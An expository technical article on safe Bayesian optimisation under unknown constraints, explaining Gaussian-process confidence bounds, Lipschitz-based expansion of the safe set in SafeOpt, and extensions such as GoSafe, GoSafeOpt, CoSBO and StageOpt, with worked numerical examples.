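# Safe region expansion in Bayesian optimisation with unknown constraints, and the role of Lipschitz constants

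## Optimising an unknown function when unsafe tests are forbidden

Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best setting of a system when each trial is slow or expensive and no known formula links the setting to the result. It uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. In safe Bayesian optimisation, every setting tried, not only the final choice, must also meet safety requirements whose exact boundary is unknown at the start. Engineers use it to tune controllers on real machines, and clinicians have used it to choose electrical stimulation patterns for a patient with a spinal cord injury, for whom a bad pattern can cause pain.

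In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned the flight controller of a small four-rotor drone. The controller had two adjustable numbers, a time constant (smaller values make the drone chase its target position more aggressively) and a damping ratio. For each pair of numbers, the drone made a one-metre move, and the researchers calculated its tracking error from a five-second recording. In one run, the only safety requirement was a minimum level of tracking performance. The search moved towards time constants as low as 0.3, where the controller amplified measurement noise, and the run ended in a serious crash. The researchers then added a requirement that the drone's angular velocity stay at or below 0.5 radians per second, because a drone that oscillates around its target is close to losing control. With that limit in place, the search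 still found a better controller, and it stopped expanding before it broke either requirement. Both runs used the same method but different safety requirements, and guarantees in this field cover only the quantities that the engineer chooses to measure.

### The problem, and how it differs from constrained optimisation

Let D be the set of possible settings and x one of them. The utility function f(x) is the unknown quantity to maximise. Each safety function g_i(x) is another unknown quantity, with a threshold h_i below which it must not fall. The task is to

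maximise f(x) over x in D, subject to g_i(x) ≥ h_i for i = 1, …, n,

while choosing test points x_1, x_2, … that all satisfy g_i(x_t) ≥ h_i as well. For the drone, x is the pair of controller numbers, f is the tracking performance, and one safety function is 0.5 minus the largest angular velocity during the move, with a threshold of zero. Each test returns the values of f and the g_i with some random noise added. Noise and finite data rule out certainty, so the requirement is probabilistic: with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user picks, every test in the whole run is safe.

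Ordinary Bayesian optimisation does not rule out unsafe tests. A standard rule, GP-UCB, tests the point where the predicted value plus a multiple of its uncertainty is largest. This favours poorly understood regions, where the true value could be high but could also be unsafe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, ran GP-UCB on a database of film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, its recommendations included *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which that user had rated below the threshold. GP-UCB also fell below the safety threshold fairly quickly on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries.

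Constrained Bayesian optimisation requires the final answer to satisfy the constraints, but not every point tested along the way. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) gives the example of a company that wants a low-calorie biscuit that at least 95% of tasters still like. Nobody knows in advance which recipes will pass, but a failed recipe only uses up one taste test and gives some information about where the boundary lies, so the method can try recipes that may fail. It scores each point by multiplying the expected improvement by the probability that the constraints hold there, and can therefore choose a risky point if the expected improvement is large enough. Until it finds an acceptable point, it tests wherever the constraints are most likely to hold and moves on if the test fails.

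Gelbart and colleagues recognised that this is sometimes unacceptable. Some mixtures of reagents explode, and they remark that nobody wants to find that boundary by "trial and error explosions". They have the user specify the forbidden mixtures beforehand. Safe Bayesian optimisation is for problems where the boundary is unknown and crossing it is still unacceptable. In their review of 110 hardware studies, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between constrained methods, which require a feasible final solution, and safe methods, which require every sample to be feasible. They also mention an intermediate kind of problem, where the experimenter can tolerate a fixed number of violations.

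Making a constrained method more cautious is a poor way to make it safe. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, tried this with the biscuit method on artificial test functions. The method's safety condition applies to one step at a time, so to keep the total failure probability to 0.1 over 100 tests, they had to allow only 0.001 per test. Under that limit, the method explored so cautiously that it failed to find the best point.

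Research on the safe version began in 2015, when Schreiter and colleagues proposed a way to learn about a system while keeping the probability of failure under a bound (*Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*). They tested it on an inverted pendulum. That year, Sui and colleagues added the search for a maximum, and most later work starts from their version of the problem.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

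To call an untested point safe, the experimenter must reason from the points already tested. The usual tool is a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for an unknown function at every point. Under a GP, the function's values at any finite collection of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Before any data arrive, a prior mean, which most authors set to zero everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x′) determine that distribution. The kernel gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. If the covariance is large, we can learn a lot about the value at x′ by measuring at x.

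The drone experiments used a kernel from the Matérn family,

k(x, x′) = κ² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r), where r is the distance between x and x′ divided by ℓ.

The amplitude κ sets how far the function's values typically lie from the mean. Before any measurement, the model gives a probability of 0.68 that the value at a given point is within κ of the mean. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between values falls with distance. With this kernel, the correlation is 0.48 between points one length scale apart and 0.14 between points two length scales apart. If the length scale is short, the function can change quickly and each test gives information only about nearby points. For the angular-velocity requirement, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose κ = 0.25 and ℓ = 0.2. They fixed these values before the experiment and did not update them during it, because refitting a kernel to data that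 the search selected can produce intervals that miss the true function.

After t measurements the model yields a new mean and a new variance at every point:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y_t is the list of measured values, k_t(x) the list of covariances between x and the tested points, K_t the table of covariances among the tested points, I the identity matrix and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. The noise level σ, without a subscript, differs from the model's uncertainty σ_t(x). The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, in which nearby tests usually get the most weight. The variance is its prior value κ² minus a reduction due to the tests. The second formula does not contain y_t, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends on where the tests were, not on their results.

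The table shows the effect for κ = 1, σ = 0.1 and a single test that returned the value 2. The last column gives the mean plus or minus two standard deviations.

| Distance from the test, in length scales | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 to 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.62 | 0.31 to 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 | −0.80 to 2.71 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.99 | −1.70 to 2.26 |

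If the threshold is zero, the interval half a length scale away is still entirely in the safe range. At one full length scale, the lower end of the interval is below zero, even though the predicted value is well above zero. Whether a point can be classed as safe depends on the lower end, which falls much faster than the mean.

### Confidence intervals that hold everywhere and at all times

Before the t-th test, the confidence interval at x runs from a lower bound l_t(x) to an upper bound u_t(x), which are

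μ_{t−1}(x) ± β_t σ_{t−1}(x).

The scaling factor β_t is the number of standard deviations on each side of the mean. (Several papers write √β_t instead, but all the formulas below use β_t.) The table used β = 2, a common choice in practice. For a Gaussian variable, a lower bound two standard deviations below the mean fails about 2.3% of the time. Over 30 tests, if the errors were independent, the chance that all 30 bounds hold would be 0.977³⁰, or about one half.

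Real errors are not independent. A search also picks each test using the intervals of all the candidate points, so its choice depends on noise in the earlier results. A point may look safe because an earlier measurement came out too high. A confidence interval for one point chosen in advance therefore offers little assurance about a point selected using the data. The safety guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies inside its interval at every point of D and every time t simultaneously. If this holds, neither the order of the tests nor the rule that picked them matters.

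Sui and colleagues in 2018 obtained such intervals from a theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan, published the year before, by setting

β_t = B + σ√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))).

The norm bound B limits how large and how rough the unknown function may be. Each kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, together with the limits of such sums. B is an upper bound on the unknown function's norm in this space. For the Matérn kernel above with κ = 1, take two points half a length scale apart. A function with the value 1 at both can have a norm as small as 1.06, while a function that changes from 1 at the first point to −1 at the second needs a norm of at least 3.05. A bound of B = 2 therefore allows some functions of the first kind but none of the second. The bound also limits the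 function's values, since |g(x)| can never exceed Bκ. The user has to supply B before the search starts, which is difficult because the function is unknown.

The 2018 paper uses B slightly inconsistently. Its theorems require the squared norm to be at most B, while the formula for β_t uses B as a bound on the norm itself. This is harmless when B ≥ 1, because a squared norm of at most B then implies a norm of at most B. When B < 1, the theorems' assumption admits functions whose norm exceeds B, so it is safer to read B as a bound on the norm.

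The information gain γ_t is the most information that t optimally placed measurements could provide about the function under the GP model. For a set A of test points, the information is ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K_A), where K_A is the matrix of covariances among them. With κ = σ = 1, one measurement yields 0.35. Two measurements far apart yield 0.69, but two at the same point yield only 0.55 because the second partly repeats the first. As tests fill the domain, each new one repeats more of the information from earlier tests, and for many common kernels γ_t grows more slowly than t. β_t depends on γ_t because a longer run of noisy measurements creates more chances for a misleading estimate. When each test measures the utility function and n safety functions together, Berkenkamp and colleagues count all (t − 1)(n + 1) measurements in the information gain.

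The noise level σ multiplies the whole second term, so β_t would equal B if measurements were noiseless. The allowed failure probability δ enters through a logarithm, so reducing it raises β_t fairly little. With B = 2, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, β_1 is 4.83 at the first test, where γ_0 is zero. Reducing δ tenfold, to 0.005, raises β_1 to 5.55. With δ = 0.05, β_t is 7.29 once the information gain has reached 10.

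The probability 1 − δ refers only to the measurement noise, and the formula does not assume that the safety function is random. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that an adversary could choose the function and the intervals would still hold, as long as the function's norm stayed within the bound.

The constants vary between papers. Berkenkamp and colleagues use 4σ in place of σ√2, which makes the second term about 2.8 times as large. Sui and colleagues (2015) used an older result equivalent to β_t = √(2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)). At the tenth test, with an information gain of 2, δ = 0.05 and B = 2, this gives about 300 standard deviations, while the 2018 formula with σ = 1 gives roughly 5.5. With an interval extending 300 standard deviations on each side, almost no points could be certified as safe in a real experiment.

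Even the newer values of β are larger than those engineers usually use. Stenger and colleagues found that most applications set β to a constant, typically 2 or 3, and warn that this often invalidates the theoretical guarantee, even where it produces usefully cautious behaviour. The drone experiments used such a constant. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, this roughly limits the probability of failure at each test rather than over the whole run.

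### Lipschitz constants

There is a second way to reason from a tested point to an untested one, and it needs no statistics. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of points, where d is the distance between them. The constant is an upper bound on steepness. If g(x) = 1 and L = 2, then at a distance of 0.3 the value cannot be lower than 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

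Unlike a GP, a Lipschitz bound allows for the worst case in every direction. Two high measurements on either side of a point reduce a GP's uncertainty there more than either would alone, but the Lipschitz bound at that point is only the better of the two guarantees that the measurements give separately.

The two assumptions are related, though. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the probable steepness of a function under a Matérn kernel depends on the ratio κ/ℓ, so a tall function with a short length scale is likely to be steep. For the kernel above, a norm bound also sets a strict limit on steepness: every function with norm at most B has a Lipschitz constant no larger than √3 Bκ/ℓ, which is about 3.5 when B = 2 and κ = ℓ = 1. This limit is no more reliable than the value chosen for B, and because it covers the steepest function the norm bound permits, it may be far larger than the Lipschitz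 constant of the actual function. Sui and colleagues (2018) require the user to provide a separate constant L_i for each safety function, along with the kernel.

### Why the search needs a first safe point

Neither tool can start the search. With a zero-mean prior and no data, the predicted value is 0 and the standard deviation is κ at every point, so the lower bound is −β_1κ everywhere. The model could certify a point only if the threshold h were at or below that bound. But β_1 is at least B, and no function with norm at most B takes values below −Bκ, so the function could never fall below such a threshold. The prior therefore certifies no point in any problem where the constraint can be violated. The Lipschitz constant does not help either, because it bounds the function at one point using a known value at another, and at the start no value is known.

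For this reason the method starts from a safe seed S_0, one or more points that the experimenter already knows to be safe. In medicine these are well-studied therapies, and in robotics they often come from a simulation or from an engineer's knowledge of the machine. The seed does not have to perform well. When Berkenkamp and colleagues set their drone to fly a circle one metre in radius, the initial controller lagged so far behind the moving target that the drone flew a visibly smaller circle, but that controller was still an adequate starting point.

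## How the safe set grows from its first safe points

The standard rule for adding points to a safe seed comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. The GP gives a lower bound on the safety function at points already in the safe set, and the Lipschitz constant extends that bound to points outside it.

In SafeOpt, a single function was both the utility function and the safety function. For a separate safety function g, the rule is:

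x′ enters S_t if some point x in S_{t−1} satisfies l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The left-hand side is the lowest value g could have at x′, given its lower bound at x and its greatest possible steepness. The condition holds for every x′ within (l_t(x) − h)/L of x. Each safe point is therefore the centre of a ball of certified points, and the new safe set is the union of these balls.

At the start, SafeOpt sets the lower bound on g at every seed point to h, because the experimenter knows that these points are safe but not by how much. The balls around them therefore have radius zero, and the safe set cannot grow until SafeOpt has measured g at least once.

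A ball can be centred on an untested point, because a measurement also raises the GP's lower bound at neighbouring points. Any neighbour in the safe set whose lower bound is above h then has its own ball. But applying the Lipschitz bound twice to the same data does not expand the safe set further. If x′ lies on the edge of the ball around x, the Lipschitz bound at x′ is exactly h, which leaves no margin for a second step. Expanding further requires more information about g near the edge.

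### Why every certified point is safe

Suppose that L is a valid Lipschitz constant and that g lies inside its confidence interval at every point and every time, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Sui and colleagues prove by induction in their 2018 paper that every point in the safe set is then safe. The seed is safe by assumption. Now suppose that all of S_{t−1} is safe, and take any x′ in S_t. The rule requires a point x in S_{t−1} for which

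g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second holds because g(x) is at least its lower bound, and the third is the growth rule. So x′ is safe, and the same argument applies to S_{t+1}.

A point that the search reaches after fifty expansions is as well protected as one it reaches after the first, because δ already bounds the chance that any of the intervals is wrong. However, δ does not account for an error in L. If g is steeper than L allows, the first inequality can fail however accurate the measurements are.

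The three inequalities never use the fact that x itself is safe, so any point with a high enough lower bound would do, wherever it was. Requiring x to belong to S_{t−1} ties all growth to the seed, which later lets the convergence proof limit how far the set can grow.

### Why the set never shrinks

The GP's lower bound at a point can fall during a run if a low measurement nearby pulls the mean down. It can also fall without such a measurement, because the scaling factor β_t increases with time.

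In the earlier example, a single test returned the value 2, with κ = 1 and σ = 0.1. At a point half a length scale away, the mean is 1.554 and the standard deviation is 0.625. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the 2018 formula gives β = 2.355 after this test, so the lower bound at that point is 0.08. Suppose the next few tests are too far away to change the mean or standard deviation there. Once the information gain reaches 10, β is 2.529 and the lower bound is −0.03. The point would then no longer count as safe with a threshold of zero, although nothing new is known about it.

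SafeOpt prevents this by intersecting each new GP interval with all the earlier ones, so l_t(x) never decreases. If x′ entered S_t because it was close enough to x, then at the next step x is still in the safe set and its lower bound is at least as high, so x′ stays in. The intersection does not lower the probability that the guarantee holds, because the guarantee already requires g to lie in every interval at once.

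The disadvantage is that mistakes become permanent. If the kernel is wrong and an early interval is too high, later measurements cannot remove the points it added to the safe set, or a seed point that was never safe. In their drone experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used only the current GP interval, which gives up the nesting that their convergence proof needs but allows points to be removed from the safe set after new measurements.

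### Three rounds in one dimension

Let the possible settings be the points 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 2, with threshold h = 0, Lipschitz constant L = 2 and a seed at 0. The true safety function, which the experimenter does not know, is g(x) = 1.1 − x, so settings up to 1.10 are safe. Suppose the search repeats each test until the lower bound is 0.1 below the true value, then moves to the farthest point it has certified.

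| Round | Point tested | True value of g | Lower bound | Radius | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

In the first round, a lower bound of 1.0 certifies every point up to 0.5 away. The radius then shrinks in proportion to the lower bound as g falls towards the threshold. Here it halves each time because the true slope is 1, half the limit L. The search therefore takes smaller steps as it nears the boundary, where it also needs accurate measurements to detect any margin.

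The last setting certified in the third round is 0.85, since 0.875 is not one of the available points. The next two rounds add 0.90 and then 0.95. At 0.95 the lower bound is 0.05 and the radius is 0.025, less than the distance to the next setting, so expansion stops with three safe settings (1.00, 1.05 and 1.10) still uncertified.

### The reachable safe set

Since a safe search may stop before it has found every safe point, it is unreasonable to judge it against the best safe setting in the whole domain. Sui and colleagues defined a benchmark that takes the seed into account. For any set S of safe points and any accuracy ε, let

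The set R_ε(S) consists of S and every x in D for which some x′ in S satisfies g(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h.

This operator is the growth rule with the lower bound replaced by the true value minus ε. It gives the points that the search could certify as safe in one step if it knew g to within ε everywhere in S. The ε is needed because the search cannot learn g exactly from noisy measurements. Applying the operator again adds the points that can be certified from the enlarged set. On a finite domain, the set eventually stops growing, and the final set, written R̄_ε(S_0), is the reachable safe set.

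The example above follows this operator with ε = 0.1, so the reachable safe set runs from 0 to 0.95. With ε = 0, the steps reach 0.55, 0.80, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05. Even perfect knowledge of g at every certified point would not certify 1.10, because the margin at 1.05 is too small to cover the step to 1.10.

These two sets bracket what SafeOpt can do. While the intervals hold, l_t is never above g, so S_t always stays inside R̄_0(S_0). The convergence theorem guarantees that the search will eventually do about as well as it could on R̄_ε(S_0). Its benchmark is

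f*_ε = the maximum of f(x) over x in R̄_ε(S_0),

and the final recommendation must come within ε of this value. If the utility in the example keeps rising up to x = 1.10, the benchmark is the utility at 0.95.

Sui and colleagues use the reachable safe set as their benchmark because, they argue, no algorithm that learns the function only to within ε can certify a point outside it. That is true if the Lipschitz constant is the only way to reason about untested points. A GP can sometimes certify points outside the set because it combines several measurements, and Sui and colleagues describe a variant of SafeOpt that also accepts any point whose own GP lower bound is at or above the threshold. The reachable safe set is therefore a fair benchmark for the Lipschitz rule, but not a limit on every method.

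The position of the seed matters even within one connected safe region. Suppose the seed in the example were 0.95 instead of 0. At an accuracy of 0.1, its lower bound would be 0.05 and its radius 0.025, so the reachable safe set would be that single point, even though a search starting at 0 can reach 0.95. A seed that is only just safe leaves the search almost no room to expand, so it is better to start well inside the safe region.

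### Several constraints at once

With n safety functions, a point must pass the test for each of them:

x′ enters S_t if, for every i from 1 to n, some x in S_{t−1} satisfies l_t^i(x) − L_i · d(x, x′) ≥ h_i.

Here l_t^i is the lower bound on g_i. The point x may be different for each constraint. Suppose that safe settings a and b lie on opposite sides of x′, each 0.5 away, and that both constraints have L_i = 2 and h_i = 0. Certifying x′ requires a lower bound of at least 1.0 for each constraint. If the lower bounds on g_1 and g_2 are 1.2 and 0.2 at a, and 0.2 and 1.2 at b, neither setting can certify x′ alone. The rule still certifies x′ by using a for the first constraint and b for the second. The safety proof still holds because it applies to each constraint separately.

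Dividing a margin by L_i gives a distance, so the rule can handle constraints in different units, such as a temperature and a gripping force. The certificate around a point extends only as far as the shortest radius among the constraints. Berkenkamp and colleagues use one shared constant L to simplify the notation, but note that each function may have its own. A shared constant must be large enough for the steepest function, which makes the radii for less steep functions smaller than necessary.

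### Safe regions on the far side of a gap

Suppose the safety function in the one-dimensional example is g(x) = |x − 1.3| − 0.2 for x from 0 to 2. It is the same as before near the seed, but it is negative between 1.1 and 1.5 and then rises to 0.5 at x = 2. If the best setting is at 1.8, a search that starts at 0 will never find it.

If the Lipschitz constant is valid, no ball contains an unsafe point, so a ball cannot reach across an unsafe gap. In one dimension a ball is an interval, so a ball centred on the left of the gap that contained a point on the right would also contain the gap. The same holds in more dimensions, because a ball contains the whole straight line from its centre to any of its points. This is true however narrow the gap is and however many measurements are taken.

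A passage that is entirely safe can also block the search. In the example, settings are 0.05 apart, so the search can move from one to the next only if the true margin is at least ε + L × 0.05 = 0.2. If g fell to 0.1 between the two regions, which is still safe, and then rose again, the search would stop at the dip.

Machine tuning problems can have separate safe regions. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that the stable settings of a linear control system can form several disconnected areas. The simplest remedy is to start with safe points in each region, but the experimenter must know about the regions beforehand.

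### Crossing a gap with a backup controller

SafeOpt treats each test as a single event in which the experimenter picks a setting and then learns whether it was safe. But a test on a machine takes time, and a bad controller usually doesn't cause a failure immediately. If someone monitors the machine and can switch to a good controller quickly enough, testing an unsafe setting need not lead to a failure. Baumann and colleagues built GoSafe on this idea.

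GoSafe keeps track of pairs, each consisting of a controller setting and a starting state of the machine (its positions, angles and velocities). A pair is safe if the machine, started in that state with that controller, never violates a constraint. The growth rule is the same as before except that it needs two Lipschitz constants, one for changes in the setting and one for changes in the state. The search then has three stages:

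1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it has explored the region around the seed.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to learn which controllers can keep the machine safe from which states. These become the backups.
3. It tries settings outside the safe set while monitoring the state. If the machine reaches the border of the states for which a backup exists, the backup takes over.

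If a test in the third stage ends without the backup taking over, the setting was safe. GoSafe then adds it to the safe set and explores around it as in the first stage. If the backup takes over, GoSafe temporarily excludes the setting. A takeover does not prove that the setting was unsafe, so GoSafe can test it again once it has backups for more states.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced at its end. They tuned two numbers in the controller and required both the arm and the pole to stay within 90 degrees of their target positions. After 20 tests in the first stage and 100 in the second, the search began testing settings outside the safe set. The backup controller interrupted most of these tests, but the search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the best in the first.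 The pole never fell. The constrained method of Gelbart and colleagues found a similarly good controller after 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, with ten and seven failures respectively. It used a longer length scale to explore faster, so the comparison is not entirely even.

The safety guarantee assumes that the experimenter can observe the state continuously and knows both Lipschitz constants. The pendulum's sensors delivered 50 readings a second, and the researchers had the backup take over whenever the lower bound for the current state fell below a fixed value, which left some margin for changes between readings. GoSafe finds the best setting in the whole domain only if that setting keeps the machine within the states that the search can learn to be safe. If the best setting takes the machine outside those states, even briefly, the backup interrupts it every time.

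The second stage can also require many tests, since the number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the experimenter must be able to start the machine in any chosen state. *Scalable Safe Exploration for Global Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, GoSafeOpt, that removes this stage. It uses the fact that the future behaviour of such a machine depends only on its present state and its controller. If a test was safe from beginning to end, the same controller is also safe from every state the machine passed through. Each ordinary test therefore provides a backup for a series of states, with no extra experiments.

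To decide when to intervene, GoSafeOpt applies the Lipschitz rule to states. It lets a risky test continue as long as the current state s is close enough to some stored state s′, from which a stored controller x′ is safe:

l_t(x′) ≥ h + L_s · (d(s, s′) + Ξ).

Here L_s is the Lipschitz constant for changes in the state, and Ξ is the most the state can change between two sensor readings. With several constraints, the condition must hold for each one. If the lower bound is 1.0, h = 0, L_s = 2 and Ξ = 0.1, the test may continue while the machine is within 0.4 of the stored state. Without Ξ, the limit would be 0.5, and the machine could pass it before the next reading.

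Sukhija and colleagues applied GoSafeOpt to a robot arm with seven joints. In simulation, they tuned two controller parameters for a system with six state variables, in 20 runs of 200 tests each. SafeOpt made no lasting improvement on its initial controller, while GoSafeOpt found several separate safe regions and a much better controller. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's tests were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. The failures happened not during the jumps but during ordinary local expansion in a newly found region, where the researchers suspect that the constraint function is rougher. The kernel and Lipschitz constants that suit the region around the seed may not suit a region across a gap. On the physical arm, which had to follow a path close to a wall, all tests were safe in three runs of 50 tests each.

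GoSafeOpt is guaranteed to find the best safe setting only if that setting belongs to a discoverable set, which Sukhija and colleagues define as a set of settings that the algorithm will at some point include in its safe set. This condition is nearly circular on its own, but they argue that it usually holds in tasks such as following a path, because good controllers tend to take the machine through similar states. GoSafeOpt also learns backups for fewer states than GoSafe, so it may interrupt tests that GoSafe would have let finish.

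Both methods apply only to systems that change over time and can be switched to a backup during a test. They can't protect against a stimulation pattern that causes pain as soon as it begins, because there is no time to switch. The constraints must also concern the state at each moment, such as the distance to an obstacle. If the constraint instead limits a total, such as the energy used over a whole run, the parts before and after the switch could each stay within the limit while their sum exceeds it.

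### Borrowing safe points from a similar problem

Where no backup is possible, the search still depends on its seed. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, address this problem in mobile networks, where an operator wants to adjust an antenna's tilt or beam width without leaving too many users with a poor signal. They note that a small or badly placed seed can leave the search stuck at a local optimum. To avoid this, their algorithm, CoSBO, starts by finding the antenna whose past behaviour correlates most strongly with the new one's. It adds ten of that antenna's data points to the new antenna's GP before the first test, then runs the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt by Berkenkamp and colleagues.

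In one example, the borrowed points produced three separate safe regions at the start, and the search explored all of them. Across 15 simulated networks with ten starting points each, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven tests sooner than the same algorithm without borrowed data. In a live network, where one test can take a day, that would save about a week. For beam width, the advantage was small and limited to the early tests.

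CoSBO can reach the regions across a gap only because another antenna has already supplied information about them, so the reliability of a certificate there depends on how similar the two antennas are. The confidence intervals allow for noise in measurements of g, but the borrowed points describe a different function. Castell Blasco and Bouton reduce this risk by having the GP treat borrowed points as less certain when the correlation between the antennas is weaker. The new antenna has no data yet on the parameter being tuned, so they have to estimate the correlation from another parameter, for example from beam width when tuning tilt. When they chose the least similar antennas, with an average correlation of 0.15 for tilt, the borrowed points gave no advantage.

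## StageOpt expands the safe set first and optimises second

The growth rule determines which points become safe after a measurement, but not where to measure. A test can help to enlarge the safe set or to locate the best setting inside it, and the most useful point for one purpose is often a poor choice for the other. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles the two purposes in turn, using the first T_0 of its T tests for expansion and the remaining T_1 = T − T_0 for optimisation. It certifies points by the same rule as SafeOpt, so the two algorithms differ only in which safe points they test and when.

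### Expanders

Measuring a point deep inside the safe set rarely enlarges it, because the ball around that point contains only points that are already safe. StageOpt therefore limits its expansion tests to expanders, the safe points whose measurement could, at best, certify new points. "At best" means that the true value turns out to equal the upper bound. With one safety function, a point x in S_t is an expander if

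u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside S_t.

This is the growth rule with the upper bound in place of the lower bound, so it gives the points that might become safe rather than those that are safe now.

Take the earlier one-dimensional example, with g(x) = 1.1 − x, h = 0, L = 2 and settings 0.05 apart. Suppose that the safe set runs from 0 to 0.50 and that three of its settings have these intervals:

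| Setting | Interval for g | Width | Could certify up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.12 | 0.12 | 0.560 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 to 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| 0.50 | −0.10 to 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.050 |

The lower bound at 0.50 is negative because it comes from the GP, which has little data there. The setting is still safe because the Lipschitz bound from 0 certifies it. All three settings could certify 0.55, the nearest setting outside the safe set, so all three are expanders. If further tests extend the safe set to 0.75, the nearest uncertified setting becomes 0.80, which neither 0 nor 0.25 could certify even in the best case. Those two settings then stop being expanders, and StageOpt stops testing them during expansion.

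Published definitions of an expander differ when there are several safety functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues count x as an expander if its upper bound could certify some new x′ for at least one constraint. Sui and colleagues require that x could certify the same x′ for every constraint. This is stricter than the growth rule, which can use a different safe point for each constraint.

The difference matters in the earlier example of settings a and b on either side of x′, where each constraint needs a lower bound of 1.0. Suppose the interval at a is 0.8 to 1.4 for g_1 and 0.1 to 0.5 for g_2, and the intervals are swapped at b. More tests at a could raise the lower bound on g_1 above 1.0, and more tests at b could do the same for g_2. The growth rule would then certify x′. But neither setting is an expander under StageOpt's definition, because g_2 can't exceed 0.5 at a and g_1 can't exceed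 0.5 at b. Unless another expander can reach x′, the expansion stage may never certify it. The definition of Berkenkamp and colleagues avoids this problem but admits some useless expanders, such as a point that could certify x′ for one constraint when x′ can't meet another.

### The expansion stage

At each step of this stage, StageOpt finds the set of expanders G_t and tests the one with the widest confidence interval:

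x_t = the x in G_t with the largest w_t^i(x) for any safety function i.

In the table this is 0.50. The point with the widest interval is usually near the edge of the safe set, because uncertainty under common kernels rises with distance from earlier tests. After each test, StageOpt updates the GPs, the safe set and the expanders. The safe set often stays the same for several tests while the intervals narrow, then grows when a lower bound becomes high enough. The new points usually have wide intervals, and many of them are expanders.

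Schreiter and colleagues instead test the most uncertain point in the whole safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues consider this wasteful for optimisation because it means learning the entire function. StageOpt avoids much of this waste by testing only expanders. It counts the new points that each expander might certify as safe, but uses the count only to check that it is above zero. An expander that could add one point therefore ranks above one that could add fifty if the first has a slightly wider interval.

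Expansion stops when every expander's interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε, for every safety function. At least with one safety function, the safe set then includes every point within reach at accuracy ε. To see why, suppose that the true value at a safe point x is high enough to certify x′ with ε to spare. If x′ were still uncertified, x would be an expander, so its lower bound would be less than ε below the true value. But that lower bound would be high enough to certify x′, so x′ must already be in the safe set. Sui and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of tests that expansion takes.

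If the intervals become this narrow before T_0 tests, StageOpt starts optimising early. Sui and colleagues' pseudocode in the conference version of the paper swaps the two cases, so it optimises while the expanders are still uncertain and measures them once their values are known to within ε. The version they posted online corrects the main algorithm, but the variant for preference data still contains the error.

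### GP-UCB in the optimisation stage

Once the safe set is large enough, the problem becomes almost an ordinary one: find the maximum of f, using only points in S_t. Any standard method of Bayesian optimisation can do this. Sui and colleagues use GP-UCB, the rule that ran into unsafe films and muscle responses when it could test any point. Here it can test only safe points:

x_t = the x in S_t with the largest μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x),

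where the mean and standard deviation are those of the utility function. The sum is the upper bound on f at x. The next table gives three safe settings, with β = 2.

| Setting | Mean utility | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

GP-UCB tests B because its upper bound is 1.6 and A's is 1.2, even though the model predicts a higher utility for A. If B gives a poor result, its upper bound falls and the search moves elsewhere.

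Testing the setting with the highest upper bound, x_t, also limits how far the test can fall short of the best setting in the safe set, x*. If the intervals hold, f(x*) is at most the upper bound at x*, which is at most the upper bound at x_t. The true utility at x_t is at least its lower bound, so the shortfall f(x*) − f(x_t) is at most the width of the interval at x_t, which is 2β_tσ_{t−1}(x_t). For B this is 1.6. As tests accumulate, the intervals at the chosen points narrow on average, and the average shortfall falls with them. Sui and colleagues use this argument to show that the optimisation stage eventually tests a setting within a chosen accuracy ζ of the best.

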